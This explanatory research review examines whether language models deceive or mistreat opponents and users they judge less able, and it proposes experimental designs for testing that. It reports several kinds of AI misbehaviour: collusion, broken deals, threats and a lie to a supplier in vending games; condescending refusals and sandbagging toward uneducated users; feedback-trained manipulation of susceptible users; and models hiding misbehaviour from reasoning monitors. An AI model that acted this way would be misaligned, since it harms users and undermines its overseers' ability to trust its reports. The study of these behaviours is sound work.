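Opus broke 11 agreements in the July games, Sol two and Kimi one. To tell whether Opus was less reliable with Kimi than with Sol, we would need to know how many agreements it made with each and which ones it broke. Breaking promises didn't make Opus the winner. It led the ranking on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where the models played alone, with $11,182 against Sol's $9,619. The trade-press report *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) gives the $11,182 as the result of the competition, which makes the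 collusion look much more profitable than it was.

In wholesale deals, models came closest to pressuring a particular rival. Opus 5 offered competitors discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan for "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In its games with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable started price collusion. A seller can give each wholesale customer different terms, so these offers could show whether a model is harder on weak rivals, but the published examples don't compare the terms offered to strong and weak ones.

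Claude models also differ from one version to the next. In each of its six Arena games, Opus 5 either suggested fixing prices or went along with a rival's suggestion. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding roughly thirty times but decided against it each time. A difference in training may explain this. It is at least as plausible as the explanation that Opus 5.5 behaved well because its opponents were strong, though both rivals had made more money alone than it had. Deciding between the two explanations would require testing both versions against the same rivals.

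Opus 5.5 still lied to a new supplier in one solo game. It multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and said the results were its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, so Opus 5.5 probably hadn't just forgotten the real prices. But suppliers set the prices a model pays, while rivals compete for its customers, so a model could lie to suppliers and refuse to collude with rivals without considering how capable either was.

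The models also paid attention to the rules of the simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8 considers whether it might be reported for collusion, then notes that the simulation allows players to coordinate prices. Its willingness to collude may therefore have depended on whether it expected to be punished, regardless of who its competitors were.

### Equal offers and unequal prices

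A fixed bargaining policy can produce the same kind of profit gap. Suppose a seller asks for $20 and lowers its price by $1 each round. Two buyers each start by offering $8. The stronger negotiator raises its offer by $1 each round and the weaker one by $3.

| Round | Seller asks | Strong buyer offers | Weak buyer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20 | $8 | $8 |
| 1 | $19 | $9 | $11 |
| 2 | $18 | $10 | $14 |
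| 3 | $17 | $11 | $17, deal |
| 4 | $16 | $12 | |
| 5 | $15 | $13 | |
| 6 | $14 | $14, deal | |

The weak buyer pays $3 more, even though the seller made both buyers the same offer in every round where it bargained with both. Opus's higher sale prices in Anthropic's *Project Deal* and GPT-5.2's larger profits when it bargained with GPT-5-mini could have arisen the same way.

Opening offers would be better evidence of unequal treatment, because the buyer hasn't yet made any mistakes. If the seller asked the weak buyer for $24 and the strong buyer for $20, with the same goods and costs, it would be treating them differently. Later offers are harder to compare. A seller might stop lowering its price whenever a buyer concedes quickly, which would cost the weak buyer even more. But it would still be treating the buyers alike if it did the same when the strong buyer conceded as quickly. A fair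 comparison of later offers therefore needs buyers who have made the same offers up to that point.

The same applies to lies and promises. An experimenter could count how often a seller invents a competing bid or fails to deliver what it promised to each buyer, provided that it has the same opportunity to gain from each. In the vending games, this would mean comparing what Opus charges Kimi for a drink when Kimi's machine is empty with what it charges Sol for the same drink when Sol's machine is empty.

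## Are models less truthful with people who seem less able?

In the vending-machine games, a model could save money by lying to a supplier. A chatbot answering a factual question has no rival and gains nothing by answering wrongly. If a model is still less accurate with people who seem less able, strategy can't be the reason, and perceived capability would be affecting its answers by itself.

Researchers have tested this by putting a short description of the user before a question and scoring the answer. One model from 2024 did much worse when the user was described as foreign with little schooling. Two other models tested alongside it didn't show this pattern in the most careful comparison. Studies of newer models have found differences, but these don't always disadvantage less educated users.

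### The same questions from a neuroscientist and a villager

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues added biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and found that models gave less accurate answers to the uneducated users. They called this sandbagging. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara point out that Perez and colleagues used models the public couldn't access and didn't report how those models performed without a biography.

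Their own study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models answered the questions both with and without a biography of the user. One biography introduced Sharon, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, and another introduced Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'". A third, written in broken English, introduced Alexei, who was from a small Russian village. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than without a biography.

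But Sharon and Jimmy differ in their jobs, hobbies and dialect as well as their schooling, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, changing only the level of education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
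|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Only Claude consistently did worse for the less educated user. On SciQ, it scored 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one, but only 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the more educated one, so low education had a large effect only when the user was also foreign. GPT-4 showed no significant differences, although it had scored 2 to 3 points lower on SciQ with other biographies of less educated people, perhaps because of something in them besides education.

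Llama scored between 12 and 23 points lower on SciQ with any of the biographies than with none, and it scored lower for the educated American than for the uneducated one. On TruthfulQA, it scored highest for the uneducated Iranian. A study that compared only the uneducated Iranian with no biography would have found a large drop on SciQ and a gain on TruthfulQA.

Claude's accuracy also depended on traits unrelated to ability. In tests with biographies based on those of real doctoral students, it was less accurate for Iranians than when it had no biography, and more accurate on TruthfulQA for Chinese students. It was also less accurate on TruthfulQA for women than for men, although their biographies differed only in the names.

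### Refusing to answer, or answering as Jimmy

These scores count refusals as wrong answers. Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused at most 2 percent from any group. In the published results for less educated Iranians and Chinese, Claude's accuracy averaged 11 points lower than without a biography. Refusals rose by about 7 points, so they may account for more than half of that drop, although the refusal rate also includes Alexei's questions.

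Claude avoided questions about nuclear power, weapons and the September 11 attacks when less educated users came from Iran or Russia. These refusals don't seem to be about ability, and could reflect suspicion about how the users might use the answers. In other cases, Claude gave the user's background as the reason. It told one user that a question's terminology seemed to be outside the experience of someone from a small village, and that it didn't want to guess and mislead them.

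Some replies suggest another explanation, that Claude was playing the person in the biography. When asked about the amniotic egg, it replied in dialect that it had never heard of such a thing and knew more about repairing cars and whittling wood, which are Jimmy's hobbies. The prompt was Jimmy's introduction of himself, followed by the question, with no explanation of why the introduction was there.

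Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7 percent of those Claude gave to less educated users, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users. Imitating Jimmy can be insulting. But if Claude was also choosing the answers it thought Jimmy would choose, its lower score reflects a stereotype of what Jimmy knows rather than a tendency to mislead him. The models in the guessing game may have done something similar when they were told in the prompt that they were as clever as their opponents.

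### What newer models do

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, failed to reproduce the finding by Perez and colleagues. In June 2024 they gave six models, including Claude 3 Opus, 750 reasoning tasks they had checked by hand. Both kinds of biography lowered accuracy by about 1 percent on average, and the models did very slightly better for the uneducated user. This is good evidence against a large, general effect on reasoning, but weaker evidence about TruthfulQA, where a model can fail by repeating a popular misconception.

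When Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their paper at a conference in March 2026, newer models had long since replaced the three they describe in the abstract as state of the art. More recent models also respond to information about the user, but this doesn't always disadvantage less able users.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 user profiles with ten attributes, including age, profession, education and health. The models answered maths, common-sense and general-knowledge questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 percent. The paper doesn't report accuracy by education, but its result means that if a model is slightly less accurate with an uneducated user's biography than with no biography, the drop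 may come from adding any biography rather than from the user's lack of education.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that on questions about emotions, user profiles significantly changed the performance of 11 of 15 models, almost always for the worse. The profiles of disadvantaged people changed more answers. Models with a "thinking" mode were less biased when using it. But disadvantage isn't the same as low ability, and judging someone's feelings is a different task from recalling a scientific fact.

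*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six models on advice about giving up smoking. The models gave fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices, perhaps because stating the basics to an expert seems condescending. The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not fully explain the gap. The models also withheld the names of drugs from teenagers, which looks more like caution about age than a judgement of intelligence.

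These newer studies show that models adjust their answers to the user, but not that they tell less educated people more falsehoods. None repeats the test that combined matched biographies with factual questions, so the clearest case is still Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024.

### Copying, simplifying and withholding

A model may give a less educated user a worse answer because it imitates the user's writing, simplifies for a beginner, or withholds or distorts something it could have said correctly. Any of these can lower its score, but only withholding or distorting information is dishonest.

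Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether models copy weaknesses in a user's writing when given no description of the user. They had a model translate Chinese speakers' chatbot requests into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open-weight models. The models seldom reproduced spelling or grammar mistakes, but they did copy weaker organisation and poorer vocabulary.

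Less fluent requests also received worse answers. Improving one aspect of a request by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher. Another language model rated the answers for quality, not truthfulness. It was shown a clear translation of the original request, so it could mark down an answer for missing something that the garbled version had obscured. Some of the drop in quality may therefore come from misunderstanding the request rather than from a reaction to the writer's apparent ability.

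Changing only the writing doesn't fully separate copying from perceived ability, because models also use style to guess who is writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that several frontier models treated writing style as a sign of an author's age, and were often confident when wrong. A clumsy question could therefore lead a model to underestimate the person asking. An experimenter could test this by keeping the clumsy wording and adding that the writer is a professor of the subject. If the answer improved, perceived ability would be part of the explanation.

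*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that all four models it tested gave simpler explanations to students with low-income profiles than to those with high-income profiles, in both India and the United States. A simpler explanation may be entirely true, and may be better for a beginner, but it can also leave out important facts. In *RephQA* (2025), training models to give more readable answers to health questions often made the answers less accurate for this reason.

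Copying can't easily explain the 25-point gap in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, because the wording of the biographies hardly changed between the educated and uneducated versions. Simplifying can't either, because choosing option B is no simpler than choosing option C. Claude answered many more questions correctly for the educated Iranian user, so it must have withheld or distorted some answers it was able to give. It is still unclear whether it did so because it treated the user as unable to understand or because it was answering as the user would.

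An experimenter could find out by stating in the prompt that the biography describes the person asking and that the model should answer as itself. It would also help to score wrong answers separately from refusals, because a confident wrong answer can leave users believing something false, while users who get a refusal usually know they are still uninformed.

### How feedback can teach a model to target the gullible

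Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Companies often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer an answer that confirms a mistaken belief. But this wouldn't teach a model to treat users differently unless it could detect which raters were likely to prefer such answers.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Susceptible users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, while the others gave better ratings when it gave sound advice. The model had clues about which group a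 user was in, because the users' descriptions implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. Training can favour this because targeting susceptible users can score slightly higher than being honest with everyone. Suppose a share *g* of users are susceptible and give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for honesty, while the other users do the reverse. A model that is honest with everyone averages 1 − *g* points, one that encourages everyone averages *g*, and one that tells the two groups apart perfectly averages 1. If *g* is 0.02, these scores are 0.98, 0.02 and 1.

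The model doesn't need to recognise every susceptible user. If it recognises a share *t* of them and mistakes a share *e* of the others for susceptible, it averages

(1 − *g*)(1 − *e*) + *gt*

This beats honesty with everyone only if *gt* is greater than (1 − *g*)*e*. If 2 percent of users are susceptible and the model recognises 90 percent of them, it can mistake at most about 1.8 percent of the other users for susceptible ones. The signs have to be clearer when susceptible users are rarer. The descriptions in this experiment were designed to reveal the trait, although Williams and colleagues report that the results held even when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible.

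The relevant trait here is how a user rates answers, which isn't the same as ability. A brilliant person who rewards flattery would be a better target than a poorly educated one who doesn't. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error. Being clever would have helped these users little, since they didn't have the information to catch the lie.

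The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but began discouraging people from making them, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

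Standard tests also failed to detect the targeting. After training in which 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before on tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Harmful behaviour also emerged when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, all of the users were simulated, and real people may give less consistent ratings and reveal less about themselves.

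Later work supports parts of this account. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training five models to sound warmer led them to make more factual errors and agree more often with false beliefs. The experiment shows that training for a pleasing manner can make models less truthful, but not that it teaches them to be less truthful with particular users.

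Wang and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no further training. They had models consider whether the user's profile and past conversations were relevant before answering. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's score for resisting sycophancy from 20.3 to 48.0 out of 100, but the model had scored 99.5 without any personal information. However, leaving that information out would also remove details a chatbot needs to be useful.

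### From users to opponents

A wrong answer to a factual question isn't deception in the sense used for the games, because the model doesn't gain from it. If Claude's gap came from its view of the user, then perceived capability can change a model's behaviour without any strategic reason. A model that behaves this way might also be less honest with a weak opponent, but not necessarily. Refusing to discuss ovulation with a Russian villager, for example, is little evidence that Claude would cheat him in a trade. A model can also give more help to a player it sees as weak, as when o4-mini finished the arithmetic for Mistral.

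The simulated therapy sessions are closer to a game, because the model's training score depends on exploiting a user's weakness. They show that a model can learn to be honest with most people and manipulative with a few, much as Fernando feared. But Llama learned this through many rounds of feedback from the users it went on to manipulate. Gemini received no training during its games of So Long Sucker, so a habit of deceiving weak players would have to come from its earlier training or from reasoning about the game. The human players in those games also weren't easy targets, since they won most of them.

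## How to tell adaptation from an artefact of the test

To find out whether a model cheats weak opponents because they are weak, an experimenter has to vary the opponent's actual skill separately from how the prompt describes it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used this kind of design with people and a learning program, and Cassel and colleagues used it with the names of two models. None of the experiments described so far used it with strong and weak players in a game where lying gives an advantage.

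The prisoner's dilemma could be extended so that two players play ten rounds and send each other a message before every move. Anyone could then compare the messages with the record of moves to see whether a player promised to cooperate and then defected in the same round.

### Crossing the real opponent with the stated one

The experimenter needs a strong opponent and a weak one, and should choose them by their scores in the game being used. A general reputation isn't enough, because GPT-OSS was ahead of Gemini in So Long Sucker with three chips but far behind with seven. Neither opponent should come from the company that made the tested model. Otherwise the opponent's strength and its similarity to the tested model would change together, as they did in Fernando's mirror matches.

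The prompt then gives the opponent one of four labels: the name of a well-known strong model, the name of a well-known weak one, an invented name, or no name. Both real opponents play under all four labels, which makes eight combinations. A scripted player adds four more. It follows a list of moves and messages written beforehand, so the tested model faces the same behaviour under every label. A tit-for-tat program wouldn't work here because it copies the tested model's previous move, so a label that changed the model's first move would also change the program's second.

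The numbers in the following table are invented. They give the percentage of games in which the tested model cooperated in at least eight of the ten rounds.

| Real opponent | Strong name | Weak name | No name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 70 | 56 | 66 | 65 |
| Weak model | 54 | 30 | 46 | 47 |
| Scripted player | 60 | 45 | 55 | 54 |

Let *a* and *b* be the rates against the strong model under the strong and weak names (70 and 56), and *c* and *d* the same rates against the weak model (54 and 30). The label effect is the average change when only the name changes:

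((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)) / 2 = (14 + 24) / 2 = 19 points

The effect of the real opponent is the average change when only the player behind the name changes:

((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)) / 2 = (16 + 26) / 2 = 21 points

The interaction measures how much more the name matters with the weak model than with the strong one:

(*c* − *d*) − (*a* − *b*) = 24 − 14 = 10 points

An experimenter who used only true names would compare *a* with *d* and find a gap of 40 points. This gap is always the sum of the label effect and the effect of the real opponent, here 19 and 21 points. The experimenter could not tell how much each effect contributed without the two combinations that use false names.

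Most of the label effect came from the weak name lowering cooperation, as the other columns show. Averaged over the two real models, the tested model cooperated in 56 percent of games when the opponent had no name, 62 percent under the strong name and 43 percent under the weak one. It also cooperated in 56 percent of games under the invented name, so having a name made no difference by itself.

Against the scripted player, the name still changed cooperation by 15 points, and the opponent's moves can't explain any of that. The effect was somewhat larger with real opponents. This could be chance, or the model may have defected because of the name, provoked defections in return and then responded to those.

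Interactions are harder to measure than the other two effects. In Cassel and colleagues' purchasing experiment, the name Opus raised the rate of giving by 44 percentage points when the other agent really was Opus and by 25 when it was GPT-5.5. The interaction is the difference, 19 points, but with 80 sessions per combination its standard error is about 10, so it could be due to chance.

Noise can also make an interaction look too large. In their card games, Shadarevian and colleagues compared how much twelve models differed in overall strength with how much each model's strength varied from game to game. The variation from game to game seemed to be 0.62 times as large as the overall differences, but correcting for sampling noise reduced that ratio to 0.34.

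Even a clear label effect could be either a best response or a habit of cheating weak opponents. The experimenter can separate the two by telling the model the opponent's rule in a further set of games. In half of these games, the model is told that the opponent will copy its previous move, and in the other half that the opponent will always cooperate. A best responder should now ignore the label, so any label effect that remains can't come from what the model expects the opponent to do.

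### What each control removes

If a model treats opponents differently depending on their labels before anyone has sent a message or made a move, reciprocity can't explain the difference. Finding no difference at that point is weaker evidence that the labels have no effect, because a model that plans to exploit its opponent may begin by cooperating to gain its trust.

Paraphrased prompts guard against effects of wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) words each test question in six ways. Answers to the six versions tend to agree, so the analysis treats the question, rather than each version, as the independent unit. For the game, the experimenter could write six versions of the whole prompt, keeping every label in the same place. When Long and Teplica reworded their prompts, many of their label effects reversed, so researchers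 should rely on an effect only if it keeps its direction across most versions.

Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change is noise. Seyedin and colleagues in effect ran a null test when they repeated their silent game and got very different contributions from Gemini.

Players have to swap seats to remove the effects of position. Shadarevian and colleagues played every deal twice, with the same cards and the two models in opposite seats. They also rejected any game in which one seat won more than 65 percent of the decided deals when both sides played at random. In So Long Sucker, four different players can sit in 24 orders, and both the seats and the colours should rotate. The prisoner's dilemma has no real seats, but the prompt usually labels the moves with letters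 such as J and F. Sobotka and colleagues found that models favoured certain letters, so J should mean "cooperate" in half of the games and "defect" in the other half.

An experimenter can use invented names for the opponent to test whether any name at all changes behaviour. It plausibly could, since Del Giudice and colleagues' groups split along labels as meaningless as teal and coral. The experimenter needs several invented names, because one that ends in "mini" may suggest a small model.

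A model's training text contains nothing about the reputation of models released after the text was collected. If the tested model responds to a new strong model's name as it does to an invented name, but responds differently to an older strong model's name, reputation is the likely reason. The new name may still reveal the company, as "GPT" does in GPT-6 Astra, so this control removes the effect of a particular model's reputation but not its maker's.

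Describing the opponent's skill without naming the model separates the effect of capability from that of brand. The prompt could give a skill score, much as Kundu and colleagues gave each agent a similarity score calculated from both agents' answers to a set of test questions. Using several scores from low to high would show whether cooperation changes steadily or only at the extremes. The prompt should describe the tested model identically throughout, unlike in Alekseenko and colleagues' guessing games, where prompts that described a cleverer opponent also described the tested model as cleverer. A maths test score would be better than a record of past wins, from which the model could also infer how the opponent treats its partners.

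The game may be familiar to the model. Newly generated games, like those of Shadarevian and colleagues, avoid this problem. An experimenter who wants to keep the prisoner's dilemma could at least change its story and payoffs.

### Hiding who wrote what in a debate

Experiments on debate show how much a label can change a model's judgement of the same content. In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. In the main test in *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), each of five copies saw its own previous answer and one other copy's. The prompt either labelled the two answers as the model's own and a peer's or did not indicate who had written them.

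Choi, Zhu and Li looked only at cases in which the two answers differed. They measured how often the model adopted the peer's answer, which they call conformity, and how often it kept its own, which they call obstinacy. Because both answers came from the same model, neither should be better on average, and a model that judged only the content should choose each about equally often.

With the labels, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the peer's answer on medical questions 80 percent of the time and kept its own 19 percent. Without them, it adopted the peer's answer 51 percent of the time and kept its own 49 percent. The labels shifted models towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four tests, and both exceptions came from Mistral 7B.

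Removing the labels reduced harmful answer changes more than helpful ones. Qwen's rate of abandoning a correct answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3 percent on the medical questions, while its rate of replacing a wrong answer with a peer's correct one fell by 14.9 percent.

Hiding labels doesn't remove every other influence. Without them, Llama 3.1 8B still kept its own answer 55 percent of the time on the medical questions and adopted the peer's 39 percent of the time, which chance or the order of the answers might explain. Style also remains visible, and Murphy's voters favoured finalists from their own company without seeing any model names.

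The answers in these debates were labelled only "self" and "peer", so the results show that models often defer to others but not whether the other model's strength matters. To test that, an experimenter could attribute the same answer to a strong model in some debates and a weak one in others, then compare how often the model reading it adopts it.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

The experimenter should define deception before looking at the logs. Otherwise, they can end up counting whatever phrases stand out, as happened with Fernando's keyword counts. In this game, a false promise could mean that the model commits to cooperating in the next round and then defects in that round. The deception succeeds if the opponent cooperates because it believed the promise. A scripted player doesn't form beliefs, so games against it can show only attempted deception. The experimenter should also decide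 in advance how to classify vague messages such as "let's both do well", which don't commit the sender to anything.

People will have to judge some messages, especially those that mislead without making a promise. These coders should see what the model wrote and the relevant facts of the game, but not who the opponent was, because they may judge the same sentence more harshly if they know the opponent was weak. They shouldn't see the opponent's messages either, since clumsy writing could reveal the weak player. Two people should code each message independently, and the experimenter should report how often they agree.

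A language model could do the coding instead. Kaplan argues that such a judge needn't be perfect for comparing two conditions, because a constant bias cancels out. Here the bias will be constant only if the judge is blind to the condition. Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from the tested model's own variation, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

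### How many games it takes

The game, and not the message, is the independent unit. A model that lies in round three may spend the next seven rounds maintaining the lie. If a game contains *m* messages whose scores have an average correlation of *r*, then *N* messages provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With 385 games of 20 messages each there are 7,700 messages, but if *r* is 0.3 they provide only as much information as about 1,150 independent messages. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. With standard errors that small, a 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true value only 57 to 76 percent of the time.

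Suppose that cooperation falls from 50 percent of games under one label to 40 percent under another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this fall, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the experimenter needs this many games under each label:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.4, this gives

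*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 384.2

which rounds up to 385 independent games per condition. All twelve combinations in the table would then take 4,620 games. A label effect averaged over two real opponents needs only about half as many games per combination, since it draws on twice as many combinations. Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 770 per combination.

Fernando had 16 mirror matches. With 16 games in each condition, a difference must be at least as large as 72 percent against 28 percent for an experimenter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Large effects, like the change in how often Gemini mentioned rotation, can still show up in so few games.

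Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination of models, game and arrangement only three times. They acknowledge that single combinations may not give statistically significant results, and they draw conclusions from many combinations together. This method can test a question such as whether contracts help models cooperate, but not whether one particular model cheats one particular opponent.

A finding of no difference also needs a margin of error. If the model cooperates in exactly half of 385 games under each label, the true effect could still be as large as 7 percentage points in either direction. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change the test could have missed, but few of the experiments on opponents include this figure.

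A study with several models, labels and measures can easily involve 60 comparisons, which at the 5 percent level will produce three false alarms on average even if no label has any effect. Shadarevian and colleagues had 60 estimates of how models' strength changed with the features of a game, and 11 remained significant after a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* results by their p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) and compares the *k*th smallest with 0.05*k*/*m*. It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Under its usual assumptions, no more than 5 percent of the accepted findings will be false on average. The experimenter should still name one main comparison in advance, preferably between the strong name and the weak name with the scripted player.

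### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer was slightly wrong. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the models scored from 76 to 89 percent. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

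Models rarely mention being tested unless asked. In Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six open models answered questions from an honesty test, and at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no sign that the model had recognised the test. But a simple statistical tool could tell test questions from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity. The tool's readings were barely related to what the models wrote, with correlations below 0.19. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in less than 5 percent of their reasoning under every condition.

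Some models have mentioned being evaluated much more often. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by the testing organisation Apollo Research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the evaluation so often.

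Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is much less certain. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened the internal signs of test awareness in three open models. This could change how readily the models carried out harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only 5 had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percent depending on whether they seemed to be observed.

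Changing what models write about being tested has also had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly in work by Schoen and colleagues, but had at most small effects on open models' answers in work by Knecht and colleagues. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it as separate, which makes these results easier to reconcile.

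Any model can recognise a prisoner's dilemma with points as a game. If it lies more freely because nothing real is at stake, it will do so under every label, and the comparison between labels remains fair. The comparison becomes unfair when one condition looks more artificial than another. For example, a prompt that describes the opponent as a weak player may look more like an attempt to provoke bad behaviour than a prompt that gives only a name.

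The real opponent can also affect how much a game seems like a test. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts of real use, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. All six judged Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. Replacing a Claude opponent with a weaker model from another company might therefore make the game seem more like a test, which could itself produce a difference in honesty.

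The experimenter can check whether some opponent labels make the game look more like a test by giving finished transcripts to a fresh copy of the tested model and asking how much each one looks like a test. Asking during the game would suggest to the player that it might be in a test. If the ratings differ between labels, the label effect may partly reflect the model recognising a test rather than adapting to its opponent. Kaplan made a similar check and found that answers to the questions that looked most like tests changed at least as much after harmful training as answers to the others.

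With open models, the experimenter could also repeat the games with test awareness suppressed. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints (notes on the kind of data each part of a program uses) more often during tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did in ordinary use. A plausible task may also reduce test awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario seemed.

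### What a model's reasons can prove

Suppose the tested model writes in its private reasoning that the opponent is weak and will believe anything, then makes a false promise. The reasoning is good evidence that the promise wasn't a slip, because the model wrote down the plan first. It also shows that the model had assessed the opponent's ability by the time it acted. But it doesn't show that this assessment caused the lie, because the model might have lied to a strong opponent too and written down a different reason.

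If a model's reasoning doesn't mention the test or the opponent, that proves even less. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few explicit mentions of being tested, but says models are probably sometimes aware of it without revealing this in their reasoning. The work on preference cues found that whether a model mentions a piece of information can also depend on where the information came from. A model might discuss an opponent's name when it appears in its instructions but not when a search tool returns it, even if the name affects its play equally in both cases.

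Training can also make a model's stated reasons misleading. Kaplan cites work by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving, but its reasoning began to look innocent.

Kaplan's experiment shows that reasoning can affect an answer through more than its content. A small Qwen model was trained on a mixture of correct and subtly harmful medical advice. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked unchanged until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Filling the reasoning space with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, though this estimate is less certain. A test of honesty with weak opponents should therefore include games with reasoning on and off, because a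 model that treats everyone fairly when it reasons might not do so when reasoning is switched off to save time and money.

The experimenter can test whether a written reason matters by changing it. One version of the model's reasoning describes the opponent as weak and another describes it as strong, and the model continues from each with everything else unchanged. If it lies more after reading that the opponent is weak, that sentence influenced what it did next. However, the model might not have written that sentence on its own, so this test complements the comparison of labels but can't replace it.

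### When it is right to treat opponents differently

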